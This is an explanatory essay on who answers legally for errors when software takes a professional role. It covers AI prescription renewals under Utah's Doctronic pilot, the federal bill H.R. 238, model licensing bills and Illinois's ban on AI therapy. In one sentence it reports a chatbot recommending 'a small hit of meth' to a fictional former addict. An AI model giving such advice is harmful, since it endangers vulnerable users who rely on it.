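# When Law Assigns a Professional Role to an AI System: Who Answers for Its Errors

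## How professionals are held responsible, and what changes when software takes the role

In most countries, only people with a license or permit may legally do certain kinds of work, such as prescribing drugs, representing clients in court, or driving on public roads. Over roughly the last decade, legislators and regulators, mainly in the United States, have started to let software do parts of this work, sometimes under a licensed person's supervision and sometimes without it. Lawmakers have become especially active in health care. Tanner reports in *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (2026) that state legislators introduced more than 280 bills on medical AI in the first half of 2026, and that 33 had become law in 22 states by the end of July.

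The rules on professional error developed for people, who can lose their licenses and usually carry insurance. A state that gives the work to software needs another person or company to answer for the software's mistakes. Some of the new laws name that party, while others leave the question to the courts.

### One missed blood test

Suppose a doctor renews a patient's prescription for dabigatran, a drug that slows clotting and that the body clears mostly through the kidneys. The doctor never opened a blood test from the month before, which showed that the patient's kidneys were failing. The drug builds up in his blood, and he spends a week in hospital with internal bleeding. Renewals are mostly routine, but an abnormal lab value may be a reason to change the drug, a point that Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, made about software at a conference Tanner covered. *The First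 AI Drug Prescriber* (Aaron and Robertson, 2026) reports that the program in Utah's prescription pilot is due to handle almost 200 drugs, including anticlotting ones.

The state's medical board can discipline the doctor by reprimanding her, ordering more training, or suspending or revoking her license. It generally need not show that the missed test caused the bleed. The patient gets no money from this process. Discipline depends on the doctor having a license. *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) traces medical licensing to the late nineteenth century, when there were many unevenly trained practitioners and dubious remedies. The Flexner Report of 1910 then exposed how much medical schools varied, and reforms standardized training. Bressman describes a license as a combination of an entry test and continuing oversight.

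To get compensation, the patient sues the doctor for malpractice. He must prove that she owed him a duty, which follows from the doctor–patient relationship, and that she fell below the standard of care, which is what a reasonably careful doctor in her field would have done. He must also prove that her lapse caused the bleed and that he suffered a loss. Another doctor usually has to testify that careful doctors check kidney function before renewing this drug. The defense will probably dispute causation by arguing that he might have bled on a lower dose too.

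The patient can often sue the doctor's employer as well, under a rule called vicarious liability, which is part of the law of agency. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, give the standard definition of agency as a relationship in which one person (the principal) agrees that another (the agent) will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. A hospital is liable for an employed doctor's negligence on the job even if its managers did nothing wrong. The patient must still show that the doctor committed a wrong, and the claim can fail if she was an independent contractor.

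A product liability claim requires a defect, which can be a flaw in manufacture, an unsafe design or an inadequate warning. The patient has a weak claim against the drug's maker if the maker warned doctors on the label to check the kidneys. He might have a good claim against the maker of the records software if the program had filed his test under someone else's name.

A contract claim needs a promise, and patients seldom have a useful one. But hospitals and their suppliers sign contracts with one another that often contain indemnification clauses, in which one party agrees to cover the other's losses. Such a clause can determine who ultimately pays for the bleed, even if the patient never sees it. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, singled out software vendors' indemnification clauses in a liability framework of October 2026, as Bruce reports in *AMA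 lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (2026).

Regulators can also impose fines if an existing rule binds the party in question, and that money goes to the government. Unlike all of these, insurance doesn't establish fault. It pays what the doctor or hospital owes if the policy covers both the insured and the event. An insurer can raise a doctor's premium or drop her because of her record, which for some doctors is a more immediate threat than the board.

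### The same mistake by software

Now let a program renew the prescription, with no clinician reading the request, and let it miss the same test.

The medical board has no license to revoke. If a statute had created a permit for the company, the state could withdraw that, and doing so would stop every copy of the program at once, whereas suspending a doctor stops one doctor. Something goes missing all the same. The physician Azra Bihorac, in Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), observes that a physician's license binds a person whom others can examine, discipline and ask to explain a choice. A company can pay a fine or lose its license while software makes the decisions. The AMA now opposes any license to practice for software, a policy it presented in November 2026 in *Who can be licensed as a physician?*

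The standard of care in a malpractice claim over a prescribing program is hard to identify, because no profession of such programs exists to set one. A court could compare the program with a careful doctor, or it could ask whether the company tested and deployed the program carefully. The second is an ordinary negligence question and requires quite different evidence. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace in *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that the courts had not worked out the AI company's responsibility, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet."

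Vicarious liability holds a principal responsible for an agent's wrongs, but a computer program may not count as an agent. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the common law that American judges often follow, treats a program as "not capable of acting as a principal or an agent." Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes this as the apparent consensus, though some scholars dispute it. Desai and Riedl think that applying the rules for human agents to programs would be a mistake anyway. Those rules suit a person, who risks dismissal or a lawsuit if she oversteps her authority and can recover her costs from the principal if she stays within it. They argue that technical limits on what programs can do would govern them better.

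The company can still be held liable, but the patient has to challenge the company's own conduct, and courts may have little difficulty with that. Desai and Riedl cite Air Canada, whose customer service chatbot promised a passenger a price that the airline did not want to offer. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable and dismissed the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions.

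Product liability looks like the most natural fit because it never required a human wrongdoer, but it presents two problems. First, strict liability for defects mostly applies to products, and *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (AI Frontiers, 2026) points out that American courts have not settled whether AI is a product, a service, a platform or something else. Second, the patient must identify a defect, and one bad answer from a program that is usually right may not count as one. His case would be stronger if the program had no access to his kidney test, because that is a design choice. In a May 6 memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) considered a version of this issue when it weighed whether the state's renewal pilot should continue only if the software can access patients' existing health records.

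Contracts, fines and insurance still apply when software takes the role, but to the company instead of the doctor. Doctronic, the company in the Utah pilot, told Marketplace that it holds a first-of-its-kind AI malpractice policy. *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the AMA wants laws that require AI companies to carry adequate insurance and protect physicians who used a tool as intended, and that it wants hospitals and insurers held responsible when they require the use of a harmful tool. The AMA's October brief proposes dividing responsibility by each party's authority, access to information and ability to prevent harm. Under that test, the developer is responsible for the design, the health system for how it deploys the tool, and the physician for the judgment she can meaningfully exercise. The principle seems sensible, but it comes from an organization of physicians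 and shifts costs away from them.

### Could the software itself answer?

A program cannot be sued today because it is not a legal person, meaning something that can hold rights and duties, own property, sue and be sued. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) divides legal persons into natural persons (human beings) and juridical persons (such as companies), and sees little doubt that a state could give AI systems some form of legal personality. Law reformers have suggested an "automated driving system entity" for driverless cars.

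A program without legal personality also has no assets. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., touched on this in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a copyright case in which a computer scientist had named his software as the author of an artwork. The court read the Copyright Act as a whole to require a human author. According to the law firm Finnegan's summary, one of the court's reasons was that copyright belongs first to the author and machines cannot own property.

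Supporters of AI personhood mostly worry about gaps in liability. AI Frontiers describes an advanced agent that causes harm on its own, where nobody can show that a particular human or company was at fault. If such an agent were a legal person with its own money or computing power, a court could take some of it, and that prospect might change how the agent behaves. Supporters add that companies also lack consciousness, yet the law fines them. Opponents answer that developers and deployers could use an artificial person as a shield by blaming the program. *Operational Agency* (2026) sets out both positions and calls the shield the primary risk. For the bleeding patient, the opponents have the stronger argument, at least for now. A program with legal personality but no money would leave him with a judgment he could not collect, unless a statute forced somebody to fund it.

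Several states have barred AI systems from obtaining legal personhood. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, and Tennessee's governor signed a similar bill in April 2026, as AI Law Wiki's *Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) records. Other states are considering bans, including Ohio, where the General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would also declare AI systems nonsentient. Some of the sponsors gave religious reasons. The sponsor in Oklahoma, where the House passed a bill 94 to 2, wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI." Tony Rost, in The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), finds that worry reasonable but objects to the bills' permanence, since none he examined has an expiry date or a mechanism for scientific review. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an advocacy group, is challenging Utah's law in court.

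These bans on AI personhood change little in practice, since AI systems had no rights or duties to begin with. Their main effect is to stop judges from recognizing AI personhood on their own. States can still give software a professional's work. Utah, for example, has both a personhood ban and a program of AI prescription renewals. The two do not conflict, because permission to do a task does not give software the legal capacity to own property or be sued.

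### Four things a law can do

Legislators can define software as the professional. The *Healthy Technology Act of 2025*, a bill in the U.S. Congress that has not passed, would do this for prescribing. Federal law requires that a prescription come from "a practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug," and the bill would extend that phrase to AI that a state statute authorizes and the Food and Drug Administration has approved, cleared or authorized. *Is Utah's first-in-the-nation pilot program allowing AI to renew prescriptions legal*, from the University of Illinois College of Law, summarizes a medical journal article that raises the possibility that prescribing by AI amounts to "misbranding," which carries civil or criminal penalties. The bill would address that problem, but it has no provision on who compensates an injured patient.

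A state can also keep its licensing rules but agree not to enforce them. Utah's prescription pilot relies on a "regulatory sandbox" in which officials may waive laws for promising AI, according to The Next Web's *Utah let an AI renew prescriptions without a doctor*. The agreement binds the state, but by itself it does not affect federal law or the patient's right to sue.

A deeming statute treats the software, or the company behind it, as if it held the professional role for certain purposes, without making it a member of the profession. Some traffic codes treat an automated driving system as the driver in this way. In medicine, the fullest proposal is the Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill from a policy group founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. It would license companies to deliver care through AI, and where a patient relies on such a service, "a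 provider–patient relationship exists." That clause would supply the duty that a malpractice claim needs. The bill also limits liability. According to Nonalgorithmic, the physician whom the company names as medical director would carry no "per-se professional liability" for the software's output, and companies in the bill's sandbox would get a cap on non-economic damages, such as those for pain. Idaho and Iowa legislators introduced earlier versions in 2026, but neither passed.

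The bill also converts a company's two-year provisional license into a full one when its AI performs at least as well as a "reasonably prudent human healthcare provider." The wording resembles the malpractice test, but it applies to the AI's overall performance, so a program could meet the standard and still have treated a particular patient carelessly.

Finally, a law can reserve the role for a human. Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont ban AI therapy chatbots (Ruder, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, 2026). In September 2026, California barred lawyers from handing core legal work such as drafting briefs to AI, according to *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026). Reserving the role preserves the existing ways of holding professionals responsible, because a licensed person still fills it. But that person may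 not really make the decision. If the law requires only a name on the form, a doctor can end up answering for work she barely saw.

Most claims for compensation rest on state law, and federal law can block them. Under the US Constitution, federal law prevails where the two conflict, and Congress can also displace state rules on a subject outright. Lawyers call this preemption. A patient whose claim is preempted loses it even if he could prove every element, so makers of some medical devices and insurers that run Medicare plans raise preemption early in a lawsuit.

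### Five questions for each case

The cases that follow differ a good deal in their facts, and the same five questions apply to each.

1. Who holds the role in law?
2. Whose license or permit can the state take away?
3. Whom can the injured person sue, and what must he prove?
4. Who pays?
5. Who can see the records?

With the missed blood test, the first four answers all lead to the doctor, her employer or their insurers. With software, each answer can lead to a different party. A physician may be the named prescriber while a company holds the permit, a hospital is the easiest party to sue, and an indemnification clause requires yet another party to pay.

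The question about records gets less attention than the others but may matter as much. Federal privacy rules entitle a patient to a copy of his chart, and in a lawsuit his lawyer can question the doctor under oath about why she did not open a test result. A program cannot testify, and the company's logs contain the record of what data it received, which version was running and how often it had made the same mistake before. A patient who cannot get those logs may never learn that there was a mistake to sue over.

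## The federal bill that would let software prescribe drugs

The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, or H.R. 238, would add one sentence to section 503(b) of the federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which sets out when a pharmacist may dispense a prescription drug. David Schweikert, a Republican from Arizona, introduced the bill in the House of Representatives on January 7, 2025, according to the U.S. Congress record.

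The U.S. Code's *Exemptions and consideration for certain drugs, devices, and biological products* currently lets a pharmacist dispense on a written prescription from a "practitioner licensed by law," on that practitioner's oral prescription, which the pharmacist must write down and file, or as a refill that the prescriber authorized. Renewals raise a legal question because the patient needs a practitioner again once the authorized refills run out.

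H.R. 238 would make the term "practitioner licensed by law" include AI and machine learning technology on two conditions:

- A statute "of the State involved" authorizes the technology to prescribe "the drug involved."
- The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved, cleared or authorized the technology under section 510(k), 513, 515 or 564 of the Act. These are the ordinary routes to market for medical devices, plus one for emergencies.

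The new definition would apply only within section 503(b). The bill would not change federal rules on controlled drugs such as opioids, which have their own definition of a practitioner. It also neither requires nor forbids human sign-off, so a state could require it.

Schweikert introduced an earlier bill with the same operative wording, the *Healthy Technology Act of 2023*, on January 9, 2023. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and then, on January 20, to the health subcommittee, the last action listed on LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *Healthy Technology Act of 2023* (2023). According to an article on Schweikert's congressional website, it died in committee without discussion. The 2025 bill was referred to the same committee, and in August 2026 the tracking site Modern Action still listed that referral as the latest action. The bill will lapse too unless both chambers pass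 it before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

### How the two conditions would work together

Software would need both FDA authorization and a state statute to qualify as a practitioner, so either government could block it. A state could also choose which drugs the software may prescribe, as Legisletter's *H.R. 238* notes. It might allow statins, for instance, but not dabigatran.

The FDA condition has no similar link to a particular drug or task. Under a literal reading, software that the FDA had cleared to read X-rays would satisfy it, and a state could then authorize that software to prescribe. This gap is probably smaller than it looks, because FDA rules generally require a new clearance when a manufacturer makes a major change to a device's intended use.

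Few products could meet the FDA condition today. An FDA spokesperson said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) that the agency had not authorized any AI chatbots, though that seems to depend on what counts as a chatbot. DHInsights' *With UpDoc clearance, FDA sets path for care augmented by AI* (2026) reports that UpDoc, a startup based at Stanford Medicine, won clearance for software that uses large language models to help patients with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin. UpDoc's product might qualify as a prescriber under H.R. 238 if a state passed a statute covering insulin.

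The people most eager to license AI at the state level would have trouble meeting this condition. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts model bills for state legislators, treats clinical AI as a professional service "rather than a federally regulated commercial device" in its *Clinical AI Services Act*. The executives of Doctronic, the company behind Utah's AI prescription renewals, also regard their software as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. A company that relied on this theory and did not apply to the FDA could hold a valid state license and still fail the federal condition.

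It's less clear whether a waiver would meet the state condition. A court might have to decide whether software is authorized "pursuant to a statute" when, as in Utah, the statute only lets officials suspend other laws.

The bill could leave Utah worse off. Robert Steinbrook of the consumer group Public Citizen notes in *Outrage of the Month* (2026) that nobody has settled whether "practitioner" can mean a nonhuman. Utah can use that uncertainty now, but if Congress listed the kinds of AI that count, a court could infer that all other kinds do not. The law firm Quarles & Brady says in *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* that the bill could displace state programs like Utah's, though it would still give states some say. The firm also asks how a pharmacy in another state should treat a renewal that AI issued in Utah. H.R. 238 would not help much with that question because it doesn't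 define "the State involved."

### What the bill leaves to state law

The bill has no standard of care, no process for complaints or discipline and no insurance requirement. It also does not require any person or company to take responsibility for what the software prescribes. It settles only the first of the five questions, who holds the role, and leaves most of the rest to the states.

For the purposes of section 503(b), the software, rather than the company that runs it, would be the prescriber. That section exempts a dispensed drug from some labeling rules if the label carries certain details, including the prescriber's name. If software prescribed the drug, the label might name a product, and the patient would then have no named person to call or report.

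The state's statute would determine whether the software had a license that could be revoked. A legislature could create a permit with conditions and a board to enforce them. If it simply authorized the software, the state might have to repeal the law to withdraw that authorization. The FDA has powers over unsafe devices, but it doesn't investigate a patient's complaint about one bad prescription the way a medical board does.

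State law would also govern most lawsuits. The patient who bled on dabigatran would have the same uncertain claims in negligence and product liability that he has without the bill, and the company might argue that FDA approval preempts some of them. No one would have to carry insurance unless the state required it. Section 503(b) requires the pharmacist to file the prescription, but no provision covers the software's logs. Quarles asks whether pharmacies will be able to tell that AI issued a renewal.

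In the bill's defense, section 503(b) has always left licensing to the states, and it contains no malpractice rules for doctors either. But every state already has a medical board and malpractice law for doctors, and would have to build most of the equivalent for software from scratch.

An earlier version of the Cicero Institute's model bill, *The AI Medical Services Act* (2026), suggests how much a state would need to add. Besides a medical director, a licensed company would need insurance equivalent to malpractice cover and a "designated responsible official," a person who receives legal papers and certifies filings. Like the medical director, the official would not answer for individual prescriptions as a doctor does, because the designation alone does not count as practicing a profession.

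The Cicero bill would also create a Board of Autonomous Medical Practice, which would have 90 days to decide on a complete application. The governor could remove any of its eleven members at any time without cause. Any rule restricting what AI may do would need a two-thirds vote. The Cicero Institute defends this as protection against "professional turf wars," but the requirement would also make it hard for the board to tighten the rules after patients had been hurt.

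### Licensing AI like a clinician

Some physicians and health policy scholars would go further than H.R. 238 and put software through something like a doctor's career. Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, start from the bill, although they think independent practice by AI "may still be a stretch." They criticize how the FDA now reviews software. The agency has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools, mostly for narrow tasks, whereas a generative model can perform many different ones. One company may build the model, another may adapt it and others may supply add-ons, and it is unclear which of them is accountable to the regulator.

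Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, sets out the proposal. The software would first take "AI national board examinations" in specific skills, then go through a supervised pilot, a kind of residency, at accredited health systems. A license would list the tasks it may do, for which patients and with how much autonomy. Each hospital would decide which of those tasks to allow and could switch off the software if its results fell below a threshold. Every year the developer would run updated tests and report clinical results.

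A digital licensing board, ideally federal, would handle complaints. It could put a system on probation, order a patch, or suspend or revoke its license. It would also keep a public database of disciplined models. The FDA could still review products before they reached the market, so that developers would not have to apply to 50 states.

Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published a more specific version in *JAMA* in April 2026. Bergman told Penn LDI that an AI system would have to match or beat the median recent human test-taker on all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination, and pass any relevant specialty exams. After a supervised period in a clinic, it might get a license to take histories and recommend next steps, but not to prescribe without a clinician. The license would need renewal every year or two. Bergman wants Congress to create an Office of Clinical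 AI Oversight whose certification would bind the states, leaving them matters such as supervision and enforcement. H.R. 238 would instead let each state decide whether to allow AI prescribing and on what terms.

Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025), in *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial that accompanied the Bressman paper, call the idea a "clever thought experiment" and doubt that a licensing body could easily acquire the expertise to judge AI. They expect that some central regulation will still be necessary before software reaches patients. Bressman and colleagues' plan partly answers these objections, because it keeps the FDA's review and uses experienced health systems as test sites. But they also suggest that state medical boards could take on continuing oversight and discipline, which requires someone who can find out why a model failed.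 Steinbrook would go further and let the state boards decide when and how AI may be used in care.

Rittenberg and colleagues also regard liability as unresolved. The Bressman proposal would hold the supervising clinician and the institution liable when the software has a restricted license or does higher-risk work, and would make the developer liable as the software gained autonomy on lower-risk tasks. This addresses liability more fully than H.R. 238 does, but it depends heavily on how the board classifies a task. Renewing a statin looks low-risk, but renewing dabigatran for a patient with failing kidneys does not, and the software may lack data showing that the kidneys are failing.

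Whether humans should supervise clinical AI is disputed. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* describes a *JAMA* article co-written by the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and Emanuel, who also co-wrote the April licensing proposal. They argue that AI already outperforms physicians at diagnosing and prescribing, and that keeping a human in the loop may make care worse. The article and the April proposal are easier to reconcile if supervision is a test that ends once the software passes. Under the proposal, a licensed system could resolve some routine cases immediately and refer serious ones to a human.

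High exam scores may also be weak evidence of how software performs in a particular clinic. Bergman accepts this, and cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a tool for spotting a dangerous reaction to infection, as evidence that a vendor's good results may not carry over to a hospital's own patients. He proposes that each hospital test the software on its own patients. That seems right, although a small rural clinic, the setting he uses to illustrate the plan, may have difficulty doing this.

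### Illinois keeps software out

Illinois has taken the opposite course in mental health care. Governor JB Pritzker signed a ban on AI therapy on August 1, 2025, after both chambers passed it unanimously, according to the state licensing department's press release, *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (IDFPR, 2025). The release cites a news report of a chatbot that recommended "a small hit of meth" to a fictional former addict. It also lists protecting therapists' jobs among the law's benefits. The Cicero Institute's model bill, by contrast, rules out protecting any profession's economic interests as a purpose of regulation.

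Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* forbids anyone to provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and keeping notes if they keep "full responsibility for all interactions, outputs, and data use." They may not let AI talk to clients therapeutically, make independent therapeutic decisions or detect emotions, and they must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts. The Act exempts religious counseling, peer support and self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy.

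A company that offers an AI therapist can be fined up to $10,000 per violation, and so can a therapist who lets AI do the forbidden work. The department sets the amount after a hearing, based on the degree of harm and the circumstances, and the offender has 60 days to pay. The Act doesn't define what counts as a single violation. If every conversation counted, the fines could ruin a chatbot company, but a single fine for the whole product would be a minor expense.

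The money goes to the department, and the Act gives an injured client no compensation or new right to sue. She would have to bring an ordinary claim, in which she could cite the violation as evidence of carelessness. That claim would be easier to make against a therapist, who owes her a professional duty and has a license to lose, than against a chatbot company, which may have no such duty or license.

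Other states have set narrower limits. Quarles notes that Oregon has barred any "nonhuman entity" from using a nursing title since January 2026. The ban stops a company from calling its software a nurse, but it does not by itself stop the software from doing some of a nurse's work. Illinois restricts the work itself, though a later Illinois General Assembly bill would exempt research programs that study AI therapy.

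## Utah's AI prescription renewals

Utah lets software renew prescriptions under a contract called a regulatory mitigation agreement. In 2024 the legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy within the Department of Commerce and gave it power to sign these agreements. The agency that enforces the relevant rules must also sign, which in health care usually means the Division of Professional Licensing. Government Technology notes that the office had signed an agreement with a company called ElizaChat before it turned to prescriptions.

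The first prescription agreement is with Doctronic, whose chatbot answers health questions for free and whose doctors see patients by video for $39. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published it as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), but all three parties had signed it on October 23 and 24, 2025. It had a term of 12 months. Most of the practical details are in a proposal by Doctronic that the agreement incorporates, so the company has to follow its own plan to keep the state's protection.

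### From pill bottle to pharmacy

A patient creates a free account, proves her identity through an outside verification service, and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. Doctronic's software reads the drug and dose from the picture and checks the name on the label against her identity. If it can't match them, it turns her away and gives her an email address for technical support. It then queries Surescripts, a network that carries prescription records between pharmacies and prescribers. If those records show a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a provider licensed in Utah.

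The software then asks the patient what the drug is for, whether it still works, what else she takes, and about allergies, side effects and recent changes in her health. It also asks whether she has had the blood tests her treatment calls for, but the agreement doesn't require Doctronic to obtain the results. The software compares her answers with clinical guidelines and either sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to her pharmacy or escalates the request to a doctor. It may not start a new drug or change a dose.

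The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists see that a renewal came from AI and can refer it to a Doctronic physician. A renewal costs the patient $4, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a note by the law firm Dinsmore.

The agreement does not require Doctronic to tell the doctor who wrote the original prescription about a renewal. Doctors often limit refills so that patients will come back for a checkup or a blood test, and an AI renewal lets the patient put that visit off. The agreement limits how many renewals a patient can get before seeing a clinician, but it leaves the number to "the accepted standard of care" for each drug.

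The attached list has 192 entries. Many are vitamins, antacids and allergy pills, but others are antidepressants, birth control, diabetes drugs and several drugs that prevent clots, including apixaban and rivaroxaban. The list does not include controlled substances or dabigatran, the drug in the opening example. The state later removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a barbiturate found in some headache pills.

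In its May 2026 memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes the list as excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. This is hard to reconcile with the inclusion of metformin and five statins, because the same memorandum describes kidney tests as relevant to metformin and liver tests as relevant to statins.

Human review shrinks over three phases. For the first 250 patients, a Utah-licensed physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review every renewal after it goes to the pharmacy. From then on, they review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month, and escalated cases are analyzed quarterly.

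Dinsmore and others report a different threshold, 250 renewals for each class of drug. The signed agreement sets 250 patients in total, but the state has since changed that rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now moves to the second phase separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. This is much safer, because under the original wording the software could have reached the threshold with patients who mostly wanted blood pressure pills, then renewed apixaban without a doctor ever having checked its work on that drug.

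The agreement lists as a benchmark the rate at which physicians agree with the software, but it sets no minimum rate.

### What the state agreed not to enforce

In Schedule A of the agreement, the Division agrees not to take enforcement action against Doctronic for practicing without a license when its software renews the listed drugs, as long as Doctronic keeps to the terms. Without Schedule A, a company whose software authorized renewals would risk such action. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the Division could act after the term ends on renewals issued during it.

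Schedule A also protects the named prescriber. The Division will not enforce the rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a provider whom Doctronic employs or contracts with, if two conditions hold:

- She relied on the software "solely by being the named prescriber."
- She did not deal directly with a patient or another health care provider.

Read literally, the second condition gives the named prescriber a reason not to get involved. A doctor may lose the protection by taking a worried pharmacist's call about a renewal, but she keeps it if she is the named prescriber on thousands of renewals and speaks to nobody. The Division presumably included the condition to keep ordinary discipline for doctors who treat patients.

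In its public FAQ, the state tells patients that every agreement names licensed professionals who are responsible for what the tool does, and that the licensing standards for them "are untouched." It also cites the physician's name on each renewal as proof of "an accountable practitioner behind every order." Those statements fit a doctor who reviews the case but not one who only supplies the name, because Schedule A suspends discipline for doing that.

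Putting a physician's name and license on each renewal still helps the program. Federal law may not accept software as a prescriber, which H.R. 238 aims to change, and the name and license let Utah maintain that a licensed practitioner issued the order. But the more seriously one takes that argument, the stranger it is to excuse the practitioner from the professional rules on issuing orders.

Schedule A does not protect pharmacists who work elsewhere. Once doctors stop reviewing renewals in advance, the pharmacist will usually be the only licensed person who sees a renewal before the patient takes the drug, and she can still be disciplined in the ordinary way.

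### Who owes the patient money

The state's promise doesn't bind injured patients. Section 4 preserves any legal remedy available to a person whom the software harms. Under Section 6, users, third parties and every part of the state government except the Division may also still pursue Doctronic. The state's consumer protection agency, for example, could act against misleading advertising.

In Section 8, Doctronic agrees to hold the AI office and the Division harmless from claims that arise from its work under the agreement. The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), in force since May 6, also provides that the state is not responsible for losses arising from a company's part in the program or from anything it does in accordance with its agreement. A patient could argue that officials approved a dangerous drug list, but the state is unlikely to pay.

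The signed agreement contains no insurance requirement. Its closest clause requires Doctronic to have the financial resources to deploy its technology responsibly. The state's FAQ, however, says that participants must either carry malpractice cover that explicitly includes AI or self-insure before they enroll any patients. The state may have added this requirement to Doctronic's contract later, although it isn't in the FAQ's list of changes to the contract. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* now requires applicants to submit their insurance policy for review.

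Doctronic says it holds a malpractice policy for its AI. Such a policy protects patients better than a promise to self-insure, because a self-insured startup can pay claims only from whatever money it has left. It also fills a gap in coverage that is likely to grow as insurers start to exclude AI from general policies. But the policy's limits and exclusions matter as much as its existence, and the agreement doesn't require Doctronic to publish them.

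Doctronic's own terms of service were a more immediate obstacle. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy found that the terms stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice," denied any doctor–patient relationship, and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, the cap would in practice be $200. American courts often refuse to enforce waivers of medical negligence, but a patient who reads such terms may never call a lawyer. The office proposed removing the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals. Its FAQ now states that participating companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

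### Apixaban without a kidney test

Suppose an 81-year-old man with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke, has taken 5 milligrams of apixaban twice a day for three years. Under the drug's US label, patients with atrial fibrillation should take half that dose if they meet at least two of three conditions: they are 80 or older, they weigh 60 kilograms or less, or their blood creatinine level is at least 1.5 milligrams per deciliter, which indicates weak kidneys.

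A hospital measured his creatinine at 1.9 last month, but nobody told him. He answers the software's questions honestly and the pharmacy records match his bottle, so the software renews the full dose for 90 days. It should have escalated the case, because he needs a lower dose and only a clinician can change it. Six weeks later he is hospitalized with a bleed.

In the first phase, a doctor at Doctronic approved the renewal before it went out. She could see his interview and pharmacy record, but she would have had to look for the hospital's test. The Division could discipline her because she made the decision herself. He could sue her for malpractice and Doctronic as her employer, though Doctronic might argue that she was an independent contractor. He could also sue Doctronic for its own negligence in using a process that renewed apixaban without obtaining a kidney test. Her insurer and Doctronic's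 would probably share the payment.

The state's May memorandum would help both sides in that lawsuit. It argues that a covering clinician often works through a queue of ordinary renewals and gives each one little attention, which supports the doctor's claim that she met the standard of care. But the patient's lawyer would quote its proposal that Doctronic release apixaban only with current laboratory values on file.

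In the second phase, the pharmacy has the prescription before any doctor reviews it. The reviewing doctor may not be the named prescriber. The Division has given up discipline against the named prescriber, but it could still act against a careless reviewer. To win damages from the reviewer, the patient would have to show that a proper review would have reached him before the bleed, and the agreement sets no deadline for reviews.

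He could also sue the named prescriber, because the waiver covers only discipline. She would argue that she never treated him, and he would answer that her license made the prescription valid and that the state called her accountable. It's not obvious who would win. Doctronic is easier to sue in this phase and the most likely to pay.

In the third phase, there is a 90 to 95 percent chance that no doctor reviews the renewal. The named prescriber has the same protection from the Division as before. The pharmacist could lose her license, but she probably did not have the creatinine result either, and courts mostly expect pharmacists to fill a prescription correctly and catch obvious errors. So there may be nobody to discipline for the mistake. The state can end the agreement at any time for any reason, and can resume normal enforcement if Doctronic breaks the terms and can't produce an adequate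 plan to fix the problem. The patient would be left with claims against Doctronic and possibly the named prescriber, and compensation would depend on the company's insurance or cash.

He needs the records to bring any of these claims. Doctronic agrees to log every decision point and keep the logs "available for review," but the agreement doesn't specify who may review them. Schedule A also exempts the software from Utah's requirement that telehealth providers create medical records and make them available to each patient. The agreement waives no privacy law, so he would keep any federal right he has to a copy of his health information. It is unclear whether that copy would include the software's reasoning.

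The state receives more information than the patient does. Doctronic must file monthly reports with approval and denial counts, agreement rates, complaints and redacted samples of cases. It must also report adverse outcomes "of which Participant becomes aware." This duty is weak because the agreement doesn't require the company to check on patients after a renewal, and a hospital that treats a bleeding patient has no particular reason to call Doctronic.

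The memorandum's proposals would probably have prevented this bleed. Before each renewal of apixaban, the software would ask about signs of bleeding, stroke-like symptoms, painkillers that interact with the drug, and recent or planned surgery. If the patient answered yes to any question, the case would go to a physician. The first fill would last 30 days. A physician would reassess the patient's kidney function around day 90 and review the case twice a year after that. The requirement for current laboratory values matters most here, since this patient had no symptoms to report. The FAQ's short list of contract changes doesn't include the apixaban protocol, so the protocol may not be in force.

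### What the evidence covers

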